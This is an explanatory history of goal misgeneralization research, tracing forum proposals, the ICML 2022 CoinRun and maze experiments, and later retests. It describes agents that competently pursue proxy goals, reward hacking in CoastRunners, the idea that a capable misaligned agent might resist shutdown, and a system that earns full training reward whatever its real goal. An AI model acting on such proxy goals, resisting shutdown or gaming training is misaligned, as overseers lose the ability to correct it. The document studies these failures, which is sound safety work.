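# From "objective robustness" to "goal misgeneralization": how a forum idea became an ICML 2022 paper

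## The idea, the people and the papers, 2019 to 2023

Goal misgeneralization is a failure in which an AI system keeps its skills in an unfamiliar situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. The usual example is an agent that learned to play CoinRun, a simple platform game, on levels where the coin it had to reach was always at the far right. When researchers moved the coin in 2021, the agent still jumped over obstacles and dodged enemies, but it mostly ran past the coin to the end of the level.

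The researchers had met through the AI Safety Camp, an online programme that forms small research teams, and they called what they saw an "objective robustness failure". A year later the work came out at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's main conferences, as *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022). This version had a new vocabulary, a formal definition and a co-author from outside the camp project. The idea had taken shape before either version, in a 2019 report and a handful of forum posts, where two of the team's four game experiments began as proposals.

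### Reward, policy and distribution shift

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. At each step it receives an observation (in CoinRun, the pixels on the screen), chooses an action such as jumping or moving right, and sometimes receives a number called the reward. In CoinRun, the reward is 10 for touching the coin and nothing for anything else. Touching the coin also ends the episode, meaning one playthrough of the game.

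Formally the reward is a function $R: S \times A \times S \to \mathbb{R}$. It takes the state the agent was in, the action it chose and the state that followed, and returns a number. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, π. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected sum of rewards over an episode:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\Big]$$

The discount factor γ, a number slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The camp team set it at 0.999, so a coin 100 steps away is worth about 9 points instead of 10. The team trained neural networks as policies for 200 million steps with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that improves a policy through many small changes. Each network had two outputs, an actor that chose the next action and a critic that estimated how much reward was still to come. The critic's estimate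 helped to train the actor, but the agent did not use it to choose actions.

The reward function R shapes the policy only during training. The trained agent turns pixels into actions, such as a jump, without looking up R. So it makes sense to ask what goal the agent is pursuing, which may differ from the one its designers rewarded.

Suppose another reward function, R′, gave 10 points for reaching the right-hand end of the level. The coin lies at that end on every training level, so R and R′ give the same reward at practically the same moment, and the agent can't tell from the rewards alone which of the two it is supposed to maximize. R is the intended objective, and R′ is a proxy, meaning a goal that correlates with the intended objective in training but can differ from it elsewhere. Which one the agent learns depends on the inductive biases of the network and the algorithm, meaning the kinds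 of solution they reach most readily. Langosco and colleagues expect the agent to learn a proxy if the proxy relies on simpler features than the intended objective, or if it gives rewards more often and so provides more to learn from. They use the term "behavioral objective" for the goal an agent appears to pursue, judging from what it does.

The difference doesn't show until the situation changes. CoinRun is part of Procgen, a suite of games that generate their levels by algorithm so that an agent can't succeed by memorizing a few of them. Procgen's designers built the suite to test how well agents handle new levels from the same distribution (the same range of possible levels, with the same frequencies). Moving the coin is a bigger change because it alters the generator itself. The agent is then out-of-distribution (OOD), in situations that differ systematically from the ones it trained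 on.

Most research on out-of-distribution behavior deals with agents and classifiers that stop working. A CoinRun agent that gets stuck or runs into an enemy on an unfamiliar level has lost its skills, which is a failure of capability robustness. An agent that crosses the whole level but leaves the coin behind has kept its skills, and in the 2021 vocabulary this is a failure of objective robustness.

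The CoinRun failure also differs from one caused by a badly written reward. In CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that OpenAI researchers wrote about in 2016, the agent piled up points by circling through bonus targets and never finished the race, because the reward did not capture what its designers wanted. The CoinRun agent scores poorly even though its reward is sound.

### Mesa-optimizers and two kinds of robustness

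People had worried for some time that a model might come out of training with a goal of its own, but the worry had no standard name until June 2019, when Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues coined "mesa-optimization" in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. The term describes the case where training produces a model that is itself an optimizer, meaning that it searches for actions that score well on an objective it represents internally. The model is then called a mesa-optimizer, its internal objective is the mesa-objective, and the objective its designers trained it on is the base objective. The two objectives may agree closely enough to produce good behavior throughout training and still be different.

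Evolution is the usual analogy for goal misgeneralization, and Langosco and colleagues use it. Natural selection favored whatever spread people's genes, but people mostly care about food, love and other things that used to go along with having descendants.

Calling a network a mesa-optimizer means claiming that it runs some kind of search internally, and in 2019 researchers had no good way to check that for a large network. *2-D Robustness* (Mikulik, 2019), a short note on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI alignment researchers, suggested looking at behavior instead. It presented a framing that four of the report's authors had developed together but found no natural place for. Mikulik wrote that a mesa-optimizer in a new situation can do badly on the base objective for two different reasons. It may simply break, or it may competently achieve something else. The second outcome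 is more dangerous, because a capable enough agent might, for instance, resist an attempt to shut it down.

On this view, robustness needs two axes, which Mikulik labelled "capabilities" and "alignment". The usual single scale measures how well a system keeps working in new conditions, and more robustness is always better. With two axes, more robust capabilities can be worse. If a system's objective is going to change in a new setting, its operators may prefer that its skills degrade too, since a confused system does less harm than an efficient one with the wrong goal. Mikulik admitted that, although anyone can measure how far a score drops off-distribution, there was no obvious way to measure robustness on each axis separately.

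In the comments under *2-D Robustness*, one reader asked for an example of a capability failure that could not equally be described as an objective failure. Another suggested robots that plan by search. Their designers write the reward by hand, so the reward is known, but the robot still does badly in a new setting because its search can't find a good plan. However, an observer who assumed the robot's clumsy path was the best possible one would infer a different reward, by which the robot would look perfectly competent. The commenter accepted this point but thought it went too far. People often distinguish incompetence from bad intent because they know more than the behavior alone, and researchers can do something similar by fine-tuning a model or prompting it differently to see whether it had the skill.

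A reader under the name William_S suggested a way to measure how much capability a system keeps off-distribution. One would infer a reward function from its behavior there, train a new system on that reward, and count the training steps the new system needs to match the original. More steps would mean that the original had kept more capability.

This objection never quite goes away, which is why a formal definition later seemed worth having. It is weaker for CoinRun, though, because it is hard to get through a whole level of enemies and obstacles by accident, so few people would call that agent incompetent.

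### Two experiments in search of an experimenter

On 23 September 2019, Evan Hubinger, the first-named author of the 2019 report, posted a proposal for the experiment he most wanted somebody to run. It was meant to demonstrate the failure Mikulik had described, in which an agent's capabilities generalize but its objective does not. In Hubinger's example, an agent learns to reach the end of small mazes, where a green arrow always marks the end, and then faces a larger maze with the arrow somewhere else. It might flounder, find its way to the end as intended, or navigate skillfully to the arrow instead. One reader who saw the larger maze was unsure which destination was supposed to be the right one, and the agent has much the same problem because the two were always in the same place during training.

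Hubinger proposed training an agent with an algorithm such as PPO in an environment full of proxies, then testing it where pursuing different proxies would lead to different behavior. He wrote more about what would make the result useful. The environment had to be natural enough to suggest that the problem occurs outside contrived cases, since it would be unsurprising for an agent to learn the unintended goal if the experimenter had made two goals identical in training. It also had to be simple enough for the experimenter to guess the likely proxies in advance, because otherwise no test could separate them. Finally, the network had to be capable of learning some kind of internal search, since Hubinger thought an agent without one would have no objective that could be wrong.

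Hubinger also divided proxies by the direction of causation between the proxy and the reward, using the example of a robot rewarded for a clean room. In the side-effect case, the robot might come to value sweeping, which makes the room clean. He expected current models to show this kind. In the instrumental case, the robot might come to value dirt in the dustpan and keep the room clean to fill the pan. He thought this would take a model that plans further ahead.

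Rohin Shah, then a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, had drafted a similar proposal and replied with a list of disagreements. He doubted that existing networks would pick up general skills in an environment as simple as a small maze, although they might in a complex one with enough data. He wanted an example that would convince machine-learning researchers and had something like Minecraft in mind. He also thought the failure could occur without internal search, since an agent could run on learned rules of thumb, generalize capably, and still be usefully described as having a goal. Shah had no plans to run his version soon and invited others to take it up.

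Three days after Hubinger's post, Matthew Barnett proposed a smaller environment. The agent moves around a maze, picks up keys by walking over them, and is rewarded only for opening chests. Any key opens any chest, but each key works only once. During training, chests are plentiful and keys are scarce, so an agent that only seeks keys does very well because it keeps running into chests along the way. The experimenter then makes keys plentiful and chests scarce. An agent that had learned to value keys would now gather far more than it could use.

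Barnett compared this to the human appetite for calories, which made sense when food was scarce and does harm now that it isn't. To test whether the agent was competently pursuing the wrong goal, he suggested putting it in a much larger maze than any it had trained on and comparing it with two hand-written agents, one built to collect keys and the other to open chests. If the trained agent behaved more like the key collector, that would be strong evidence that it was.

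In the comments under Barnett's post, readers had a brief version of an argument that would return in 2021. One liked the environment but warned that hoarding keys would not prove the agent was a mesa-optimizer, because its policy might be too simple to count as one. Another asked why that mattered, since the danger comes from an agent whose skills carry over to new environments when its goal does not, whether or not it performs an internal search.

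Both environments appear in the 2022 paper in changed form, and Langosco and colleagues credit the maze idea to Hubinger and the keys and chests to Barnett. In Hubinger's maze, the place was the real goal and the marker was the decoy. The team reversed these roles by making the reward a piece of cheese, which always sat in the upper right corner during training, so the corner became the decoy. They also listed the keys under "instrumental goals" because keys are a means to opening chests. Under Hubinger's division, the keys would count as a side-effect proxy, like the sweeping, because the proxy brings about the reward. The 2019 proposal and the paper therefore use "instrumental" differently.

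Hubinger's optimism about feasibility held up, since ordinary feedforward networks trained with PPO were enough. But Shah's reservation also had some merit, because the team did not use environments that were simple in his sense. Procgen's endless variety of levels forces an agent to learn skills that transfer, and without such skills researchers would see only an agent getting stuck.

### The vocabulary of November 2020

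The team took the name it used in 2021 from another of Hubinger's posts, dated 9 November 2020, in which he tried to clarify how the forum's terms fitted together. He used "objective robustness" for what Mikulik had called the alignment axis. He defined an agent's behavioral objective as the goal that would be recovered by perfect inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from observed behavior. An agent has objective robustness, roughly, if doing as well as possible on its behavioral objective would also count as doing well on the objective it was trained on. It has capability robustness if it performs well on its behavioral objective even off-distribution.

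Hubinger arranged the terms as a set of implications:

- Inner alignment, which for him was a property of mesa-optimizers only, implies objective robustness.
- Objective robustness together with outer alignment (a training objective that captures what people want) implies intent alignment, meaning that the agent's behavioral objective is a good one by human lights.
- Intent alignment together with capability robustness implies that the agent does not in fact take actions people would judge harmful.

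So an agent could fail at objective robustness without being a mesa-optimizer. This made the term attractive to people who wanted to run experiments but had no way to check whether a network was performing search internally.

One reviewer on the forum objected to the definitions, complaining that nobody knows what "perfect" inverse reinforcement learning is, or what counts as performing "well" in situations that can be arbitrarily strange. The reviewer asked for mathematics, at least in a toy model. Shah, who summarized the post for his *Alignment Newsletter*, preferred to rely less on the split between capability and objective. He expected performance to improve smoothly with more data and computing power, with no clear line between capability and objective.

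The camp team left these questions open. In the 2021 version of their paper, Langosco and colleagues treated the behavioral objective informally, using the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, in which a system is described as having goals when that is a good way to predict what it will do. They wrote that a rigorous definition was outside the scope of the project.

### The AI Safety Camp

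The camp brings together people from around the world who want to try AI safety research, helps them settle on a concrete proposal, and has them work on it in online sprints. Its record of the 2021 round, *How teams went about their research at AI Safety Camp*, lists six teams over four months. One looked for modules inside neural networks, and another trained agents to ask a mentor for help when they were unsure. The objective robustness team consisted of Jack Koch, James Le and Jacob Pfau, with Lauro Langosco as an external collaborator.

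Lee Sharkey, the fifth author, was on a different team. With Daniel Braun, Joe Kwon and Max Chiswick, he was building a trainable simulation of the game CoinRun to find out which situations make particular neurons in a game-playing agent respond. This is probably how CoinRun got into the other project, since Langosco and colleagues credit Sharkey with suggesting Procgen and devising the coin experiment. Koch and Langosco had each independently had the idea of demonstrating the failure. Chiswick, also an organizer of the camp, helped adapt the training code.

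Hubinger and Shah, who had disagreed in the 2019 forum discussion about how to run such an experiment, both advised the team throughout. The camp and Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that supports a good deal of AI safety research, funded the work. The camp's organizers apparently brought the team together, and the paper's acknowledgements thank them for it.

In the camp's record, the team describes its subject as agents that keep their capabilities out-of-distribution but pursue the wrong objective, which is almost the wording of the later abstracts. The one-paragraph entry adds in brackets, before giving any results, that this is broader than misaligned mesa-optimizers.

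### The documents and their dates

The team posted its paper on 28 May 2021 on arXiv, where researchers share papers before formal publication, and posted a revision eleven days later. Two posts about the paper went up on the forum on 23 June, two minutes apart. *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, by jbkjr (Koch's username) and Langosco (2021), described the experiments, and *Discussion: Objective Robustness and Inner Alignment Terminology* discussed the terminology. Shah featured the experiments in his newsletter on 26 June and was glad that somebody had finally run them.

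The work first appeared at ICML as a workshop poster, *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, on 23 July 2021. Workshops are smaller meetings alongside the main conference, and their papers do not go into its proceedings. The programme lists only Langosco and Sharkey for the poster. The workshop, *Uncertainty and Robustness in Deep Learning*, was a natural place for a paper about distribution shift, though this paper was unusual there. The organizers illustrated their topic with a network that learns to read handwritten digits and then confidently assigns a digit to a picture of a cat. Many of the hundred or so posters dealt with similar problems, such as how to detect unfamiliar inputs and how to make a network's confidence match its accuracy.

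Then nothing new appeared for eleven months. The conference version came out on arXiv in June 2022 and in the proceedings in July. Three more revisions followed, the last in January 2023.

| Date | Document | Term for the failure | Names on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May 2021 | arXiv version 1 | objective robustness failure | Koch, Langosco, Pfau, Le, Sharkey |
| 8 June 2021 | arXiv version 2 | objective robustness failure | the same five |
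| 23 June 2021 | Forum post on the experiments | objective robustness failure | jbkjr and Langosco |
| 23 June 2021 | Forum post on terminology | objective robustness failure | a companion to the post above |
| 23 July 2021 | Poster at an ICML workshop | objective robustness failure | Langosco and Sharkey |
| 23 June 2022 | arXiv version 3 | goal misgeneralization | conference authors |
| 25 June 2022 | arXiv version 4 | goal misgeneralization | conference authors |
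| 17–23 July 2022 | ICML proceedings, volume 162, pages 12004–12019 | goal misgeneralization | Langosco, Koch, Sharkey, Pfau, Krueger |
| August 2022 to January 2023 | arXiv versions 5 to 7 | goal misgeneralization | conference authors, with Orseau on the final text |

The author list changed along with the vocabulary. The proceedings again list five names, including Langosco, but Le has been dropped and David Krueger of the University of Cambridge, who joined after the first preprint, has been added. Laurent Orseau of DeepMind joined too late for ICML's deadline for adding authors, so his name appears on the preprint but not on the official conference paper.

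All seven arXiv versions share one record, which opens on the newest by default. A reader who follows a 2021 citation to *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* therefore finds a different title, some different authors and a definition that did not exist in 2021. To read the 2021 text, the reader has to select version 1 or 2.

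## What the game experiments showed

The team's four experiments all used altered Procgen games and followed the same procedure. In the 2021 version, Langosco and colleagues trained each network with PPO for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels. They then put it into levels that differed from the training levels in one respect and watched where it went. The network chose each action from a small color image of the current frame, with no memory of earlier frames. One training run took about 30 hours on a single graphics processor.

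| Game | Training levels | Test levels | Proxy the team inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Coin always at the right-hand end, beside a wall | Coin in a random reachable place | Move right, to the end of the level |
| Maze, first variant | Cheese always in the upper right corner | Cheese anywhere | Go to the upper right corner |
| Maze, second variant (2021) | A yellow gem in a random place | A yellow star and a red gem | Go to the yellow object |
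| Maze, second variant (2022) | A yellow diagonal line in a random place | A yellow gem and a red diagonal line | Go to the yellow object |
| Keys and chests | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collect keys |

The last column is the team's interpretation. They looked at where an agent went and proposed a goal that would explain it, knowing that other goals might explain it too.

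### CoinRun

On the test levels, the agent still collected the coin when it happened to run or jump into it on its way to the right-hand end. The team also tested a CoinRun network that other researchers had trained and published. It behaved the same way, so the result wasn't specific to the team's own training.

The team then investigated how much variety in the training levels would prevent this. They trained more agents with the coin in a random place in 0, 2, 3, 6 or 11% of levels, and tested all of them with the coin always in a random place. They counted a capability failure when an agent died or got stuck, and an objective robustness failure when it missed the coin and reached the end.

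Raising the share of training levels with a randomly placed coin from 0 to 2%, or about 2,000 levels out of 100,000, made the largest difference. One forum reader estimated from the plot that this cut objective failures to a third. Raising the share further reduced them more.

The same reader noticed that capability failures became more common as more training levels had randomly placed coins. The reader suggested that a few such levels might be enough to teach an agent that running right won't always work, but too few to make it good at the harder task. That is plausible, though the sweep can't confirm it. In the 2022 paper, Langosco and colleagues measured capability failures on the training levels, where the coin is mostly at the end, and objective failures on levels with randomly placed coins. Adding the two rates would therefore not give a total failure rate.

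The 2021 numbers also lacked a baseline. Any agent that runs the length of a level will sometimes hit the coin by accident, so judging whether a miss rate is high requires knowing how often an agent that ignores the coin would miss it.

For the conference version, Langosco and colleagues added a baseline by working out how often an agent would pick up an invisible coin. The real agent missed the coin less often than the baseline, even when every training level had the coin at the end, so seeing the coin had some effect on where it went. The baseline can't show whether the agent was weakly attracted to coins or whether the unfamiliar sight of a coin in the middle of a level disturbed its path.

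This is hard to reconcile with the team's statement, kept in every version of the paper, that the agent "generally ignores the coin completely". The word "generally" allows for exceptions, but an agent that ignored the coin completely would have matched the baseline. The team was more accurate in the caption to the paper's opening picture, where they wrote that the agent "often skips the coin". The main finding still holds, because an agent this skilled would not keep running past coins if it were seeking them. The agent learned a strong tendency to move right and perhaps a weak one to move towards the coin.

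The stronger wording was still in use in 2025. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, which proposes a safer alternative to AI agents, says the CoinRun agent "ignores the coin and goes to the end of the level regardless".

Langosco and colleagues softened some of their other claims. In the proceedings, and in version 4 on arXiv, they wrote that the run to the right "demonstrates" that the agent has learned to move right instead of to the coin. By version 7, in January 2023, they had changed the verb to "suggests". The weaker verb is better, because an agent drawn to the tall wall at the end of each level would behave in much the same way. The team tested that alternative separately by letting the agent pass through the wall. They also changed their list of contributions. In the proceedings they claimed to "demonstrate" that the problem can be significant even when capability failures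 are rare, but in version 7 they only "showcase" it.

The team made a similar change to the evidence reported for all four games. In the proceedings, they described the behavior as consistent across "ten random seeds", meaning ten training runs that differ only in their random starting conditions. In version 4, they changed this to "multiple random seeds". Readers of that version can't tell how many networks the team trained for each game, and the number turned out to matter for the color experiment.

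### The cheese in the corner

When the team moved the cheese out of the upper right corner, the agent still made its way through unfamiliar mazes to that corner.

In 2021, the team attributed the maze result to the same cause as the CoinRun result. They thought "move right" or "move up and right" was simple to express in actions, while finding the coin or the cheese required the network to recognize an object. A forum reader doubted this, because reaching the corner of a maze takes much more than pushing in one direction. In 2022, Langosco and colleagues dropped the term "action space proxies" and distinguished between a directional proxy, such as moving right, and a location proxy, such as the upper right corner.

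They also added an experiment, proposed by David Krueger, that placed the cheese at random within a square region in the corner instead of fixing it in the corner itself. They varied the size of the region from 1 to 16. At size 1, the cheese is always in the corner. At size 5, an agent that walks to the corner and stops will usually miss the cheese, so the corner is an imperfect proxy.

Agents trained on larger regions did better in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere. But they kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large, which Langosco and colleagues found somewhat surprising.

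The maze result is surprising compared with the CoinRun sweep, where placing the coin randomly in 2% of levels removed most of the failures. A likely reason is that the two sweeps add different kinds of variety. A random coin can lie near the start of a level, so running past it to the end earns nothing. When the cheese moves only within a region near the corner, heading for the corner first still works. If so, a few levels where the proxy clearly fails help more than many where it is only slightly inaccurate.

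### Color against shape

The second maze experiment tested whether the agent would follow color or shape, which had always gone together in training. The object moved around from the start, so the agent could not rely on its position. In 2021 the agent trained with a yellow gem and was then tested with a yellow star and a red gem. The team reported that it "almost always" went for the star, apart from sometimes getting stuck in a corner, but gave no count.

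"Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning", the ICML 2022 paper, changed the objects and reported how often the agent chose each one. The agent trained on a yellow diagonal line, then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, not counting mazes where the only way to the gem led through the red line. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 81 to 94%, so there is little doubt that this agent preferred the gem.

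Whether the agent's choice of yellow objects was a failure depends on what the designer wanted. A designer who wanted yellow objects would be satisfied, and Langosco and colleagues called the behavior goal misgeneralization only if the agent was meant to collect lines. The experiment is better read as a test of how a network resolves an ambiguity that its training leaves open.

### Keys and chests

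As in Matthew Barnett's 2019 proposal, the agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. The test had two keys for every chest.

The trained agent made a detour to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, although half of them were useless. This reduced the value of its reward, because later rewards count for less. The game shows the agent's collected keys in the top right corner of the screen, and the agent occasionally spent the rest of the episode trying to reach those pictures while chests remained unopened.

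Langosco and colleagues described the learned goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. Collecting keys also fit their expectation that agents learn proxies that are achieved more often than the intended objective. A forum reader proposed a slightly different goal: collecting all the keys and then opening all the chests. An agent with that goal would prioritize badly but would still have opening chests as a goal. The reported behavior fits either description fairly well.

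Barnett's suggested comparison with hand-written agents might have helped to settle this, but the conference paper does not include one. A plot in the paper shows much lower reward on the key-rich test levels than on the training levels. This is only a rough measure of the damage, because the comparison is fair only if an agent could open the same number of chests in both kinds of level.

The agent's attempts to reach the displayed keys are also hard to classify. An agent that pursues keys and mistakes a picture of a key for a real one has both a wrong goal and a perceptual failure. CoinRun is a clearer demonstration than this game because the agent's skills there are plainly intact.

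### Can the agent be blamed?

An obvious objection is that no learning method could have discovered which goal the designer had in mind, because the coin was at the end of every training level. By this argument, the agent found a good solution to the problem it faced. Evan Hubinger had warned against this kind of contrived result in 2019.

Langosco and colleagues accept that the reward is underspecified in CoinRun and the mazes, so the failure is unavoidable if the network's inductive biases don't match what the designer intended. They compare this to a known problem in inverse reinforcement learning, where a researcher tries to infer an agent's reward function from its behavior. Two reward functions that fit the behavior may differ only trivially, for instance because one is double the other. Or they may recommend the same behavior in every situation the researcher has observed and different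 behavior elsewhere. CoinRun resembles the second case, except that the agent has to infer the goal, and its training levels don't include a situation that would show which goal was intended.

The researchers reply that this ambiguity is normal. A failure like CoinRun's requires training levels varied enough to teach skills that transfer, and a proxy that matches the intended objective during training but not afterward. They consider both conditions easy to meet, because nearly every real task needs varied training and complex environments are full of proxies. On this view, it doesn't matter whether the agent deserves blame, because its designers wanted it to get the coin, specified the reward correctly, and still got an agent that runs past the coin.

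Langosco and colleagues seem to have planned a stronger reply. The proceedings contain an unfinished appendix on unidentifiability, in which they assert that all reward functions become unidentifiable "in the limit of general intelligence and strategic awareness". The appendix breaks off after the first word of the next sentence, "Consider". They presumably meant that a system that understands it is in training could earn full reward whatever its real goal was, so no set of training levels could distinguish between its possible goals. Version 7 does not include this appendix.

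The games answer the objection only in part. In keys and chests, an agent that only collected keys would lose reward in training. But training has half as many keys as chests, so every key is worth having. An agent that collects every key and then uses them to open chests can do as well as one whose only goal is to open chests, and it will waste time collecting extra keys once they are plentiful. The maze sweep has a similar gap, because "go to the upper right region, then look for the cheese" works about as well in training as "go to the cheese".

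Some CoinRun agents did see randomly placed coins in training. On those levels, running past the coin lost reward, so the training data favored the intended objective. These agents still missed the coin about a third as often as agents trained without them, although some of those misses may have been clumsiness. This is some evidence that a proxy can persist despite contrary experience, but also evidence that a modest amount of such experience can make the failure much less common.

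As the objection says, the experiments show which goal these networks learn when training fits more than one, and they give only weak evidence that networks keep a proxy goal when training contradicts it. But the reply is right that this still matters, because a designer can randomize the coin's position only after realizing that it might vary, and a more complicated task may have thousands of such regularities that nobody has thought of.

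### Retests, 2023 to 2026

Researchers in interpretability, which tries to explain what happens inside trained networks, later studied the networks from the maze sweep. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined fifteen of them, trained with cheese regions from 1×1 to 15×15, and concentrated on the 5×5 network. They ran it in 10,000 mazes and kept the 5,239 in which the cheese was outside the region where it had appeared in training and the network had to choose between the path to the cheese and the path to the corner.

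In these mazes the network reached the cheese 71.4% of the time, so the usual description of a mouse that walks past the cheese to the corner fits only a minority of its behavior. That description is more accurate for the networks trained on the two smallest regions, which didn't pursue cheese outside the top right 5×5 area at all.

Mini and colleagues then asked whether they could predict which way the 5×5 network would go. Always guessing "cheese" would be right 71.4% of the time. A simple statistical model did better, at 82.4%, using three distances:

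- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top right corner
- the number of steps from the fork in the path to the cheese
- the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese

The network was less likely to go for the cheese as each of these increased. The third, straight-line distance, is a surprising factor because the mouse has to walk around walls. But it still helped predict the choice after the researchers accounted for the number of steps, which suggests that the network is more likely to go for cheese that looks close in the picture.

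They also found that, halfway through the network, 11 of 128 channels (grids of numbers that roughly map onto the maze) were active around the cheese's position. They could often send the mouse to a different part of the maze, as though the cheese were there, by raising just one of the 32,768 numbers at that stage, in one of these grids. This worked less well for places far from the route to the top right corner.

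Mini and colleagues concluded that the 5×5 network pursues several goals depending on the context, so the 2022 paper's single "behavioral objective" seems too simple for it. This is roughly what one would expect from its ambiguous training. The network had learned both to head for the corner and to go for nearby cheese, and these habits competed in the test mazes. The CoinRun agent's better-than-baseline record with the coin may have a similar explanation, but the maze network alone isn't enough evidence to infer that.

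The color experiment fared worse. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) ran the original code and found that the objects were often invisible to the agent. The game draws each frame at 512×512 pixels and shrinks it to 64×64 for the agent, which leaves less than three pixels for each square in a large maze. After shrinking, a line was invisible about half the time and a gem about a fifth of the time. If the two disappeared independently, the agent could see both objects in only about two of every five test mazes. Some of its preference for the yellow gem may therefore have arisen because the gem was visible more often than the line.

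Ramanauskas and Şimşek built a smaller version without this problem. They redrew the objects in pure colors, used only 5×5 mazes without dead ends, and cut a training run from about 40 GPU hours to 40 GPU minutes. This let them train more than 1,000 agents and test them in over 10 million episodes. They also put an invisible object in the maze to measure how often an agent touches an object by accident. The agent stepped on it in about 20% of runs on its way to the real goal. They therefore counted an agent that reached one object first 80% of the time as having a full preference for it.

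The original result held up at first. Of 100 agents trained on a yellow line with different random seeds, most had a strong preference for the yellow gem over the red line, and several had no preference. But when the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many of the agents preferred the line, which looks like a preference for shape, while others still chose the gem.

They propose an explanation based on how computers store color. The network receives an image as three separate grids for red, green and blue, and yellow is red and green together. An agent can find a yellow line by using the red grid, the green grid or both, and training doesn't favor any of these options. An agent that relies on green can detect a yellow gem but gets little signal from a pure red line, so it appears to choose by color. If the same agent is given a green line, which looks the same in the green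 grid as the yellow line it trained on, it appears to choose by shape.

Further tests on plain black backgrounds mostly supported this. When agents had to choose between a red and a green line, about as many preferred red as green, and this preference accounted for a little over half of the variation in how they had chosen between the yellow gem and the red line (R² = 0.56). But one agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it may have learned something about shape.

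The researchers trained 512 agents on a white line, changing only the random seed, and found only one highly capable agent that strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. This behavior was so rare that an experiment with ten seeds would almost certainly have missed it.

Langosco and colleagues observed a real and repeatable choice in 2022, but "color rather than shape" was too broad a description of it. Ramanauskas and Şimşek caution that their own mazes may be too simple for an agent to learn anything general about shape, and they expect a more complex vision system to show a real preference for either color or shape.

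The more recent work points towards shape. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents in new 8×8 mazes to reach an object with a particular color and shape, such as a red cross. Three colors and four shapes gave twelve such objects. Twelve agents trained on one object each, and another 96 trained on one object and then a second. The researchers then offered every agent all 276 possible pairs from a set of 24 objects, running each pair 100 times. The set included a color and two shapes that no agent had trained on.

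Brown and Young found that shape usually influenced the agents' choices more than color did. An X shape had the strongest influence and the color black the weakest. This reverses the 2022 finding, but the two experiments differ in several ways that could explain the reversal. The agents in 2026 saw a larger picture of a smaller maze, so they could see an object's shape much better. Their colored goals were red or blue, which, unlike yellow and red, do not overlap in the image's color grids. Neither experiment is enough to conclude that neural networks in general prefer color or shape.

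Their data also bear on whether it makes sense to talk about these agents as having goals. The training reward did not specify how an agent should choose between two unfamiliar objects, so its choices could have been inconsistent, but they were mostly predictable. Brown and Young gave each object a single score per agent, much as chess ratings score players, and used the scores to predict choices they had held back. They got the preferred object right in about 90% of pairs. They also found that features of the first object an agent trained on kept some of their value after it had trained on a second. An agent's final goal can therefore depend on the order of its training as well as on its last task.

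*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), which is mainly about a training method meant to prevent the failure, used keys and chests again. The researchers needed to show that agents which scored badly in the test were pursuing keys and had not just become incompetent. The proxy goal was difficult to define exactly, as the forum reader's alternative had already suggested, so they recorded how many keys the agents were carrying. No test level had more than three chests that the agent could reach, so an agent with more than three keys was collecting keys it could never use. The amount of hoarding rose with the loss of reward, which suggests that the agents had kept their skills and were using them to collect keys. This supports the 2022 interpretation better than the original description of an agent going out of its way did.

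## Why the authors first said "objective robustness" and not "inner alignment"

Many readers of the Alignment Forum would have called the CoinRun result an inner alignment failure. The camp team avoided that term and explained why in the second of its two posts of 23 June 2021, which is entirely about terminology. The explanation covers how readers would interpret the words and a flaw the team had found in the idea of a behavioral objective. The flaw matters more, because without that idea it is hard to explain how an agent can be skilled and still pursue the wrong goal.

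### A term with two meanings

In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues introduced "inner alignment" for the task of closing the gap between a mesa-optimizer's objective and its training objective. In this narrow sense, the term applies only to a model that searches internally for good actions. Whether a model does this depends on its internal structure and can't be determined from its behavior. Their example is a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle because someone designed it to, but doesn't search for anything itself.

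They then illustrated misalignment with an example in which the search is easy to forget. An agent trains in mazes where every door is red, and it earns a reward of 1 for reaching a door. A reward of 1 for reaching anything red would have trained it in the same way. In new mazes with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors, the agent may navigate skillfully to either the doors or the red objects. If it goes to the red objects, its capabilities have generalized but its objective has not.

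People who remembered this description better than the definition called any such failure an inner alignment failure. Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, used the term for policies whose values lead to good behavior in training but unwanted behavior in novel situations, and he didn't mention search.

In his November 2020 post *Clarifying inner alignment terminology*, Hubinger tried to end the confusion by reserving "inner alignment" for mesa-optimizers and calling the broader problem "objective robustness".

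### Two ways to divide the problem

The team thought the two meanings reflected two ways of dividing up the alignment problem. It called Hubinger's the objective-focused approach, in which designers first specify an objective that would lead to good behavior in every situation, then make sure the trained model adopts it. The team thought this approach grew out of an older worry about very intelligent systems with the wrong goals, which naturally leads people to ask how to give a system the right ones.

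The generalization-focused approach came from Rohin Shah. Designers first get the behavior they want in training, which Shah called "strong performance in normal situations", and then make sure the model behaves acceptably everywhere else, which he called "acceptable behavior in all situations". Neither step refers to the model's objective.

The first step in both approaches is "outer alignment", but Hubinger and Shah define it differently. For Hubinger, an objective is outer aligned if any model that performed optimally on it, given perfect training and unlimited data, would have a goal that is good for people. For Shah, it is outer aligned if it produces the desired behavior on the training distribution.

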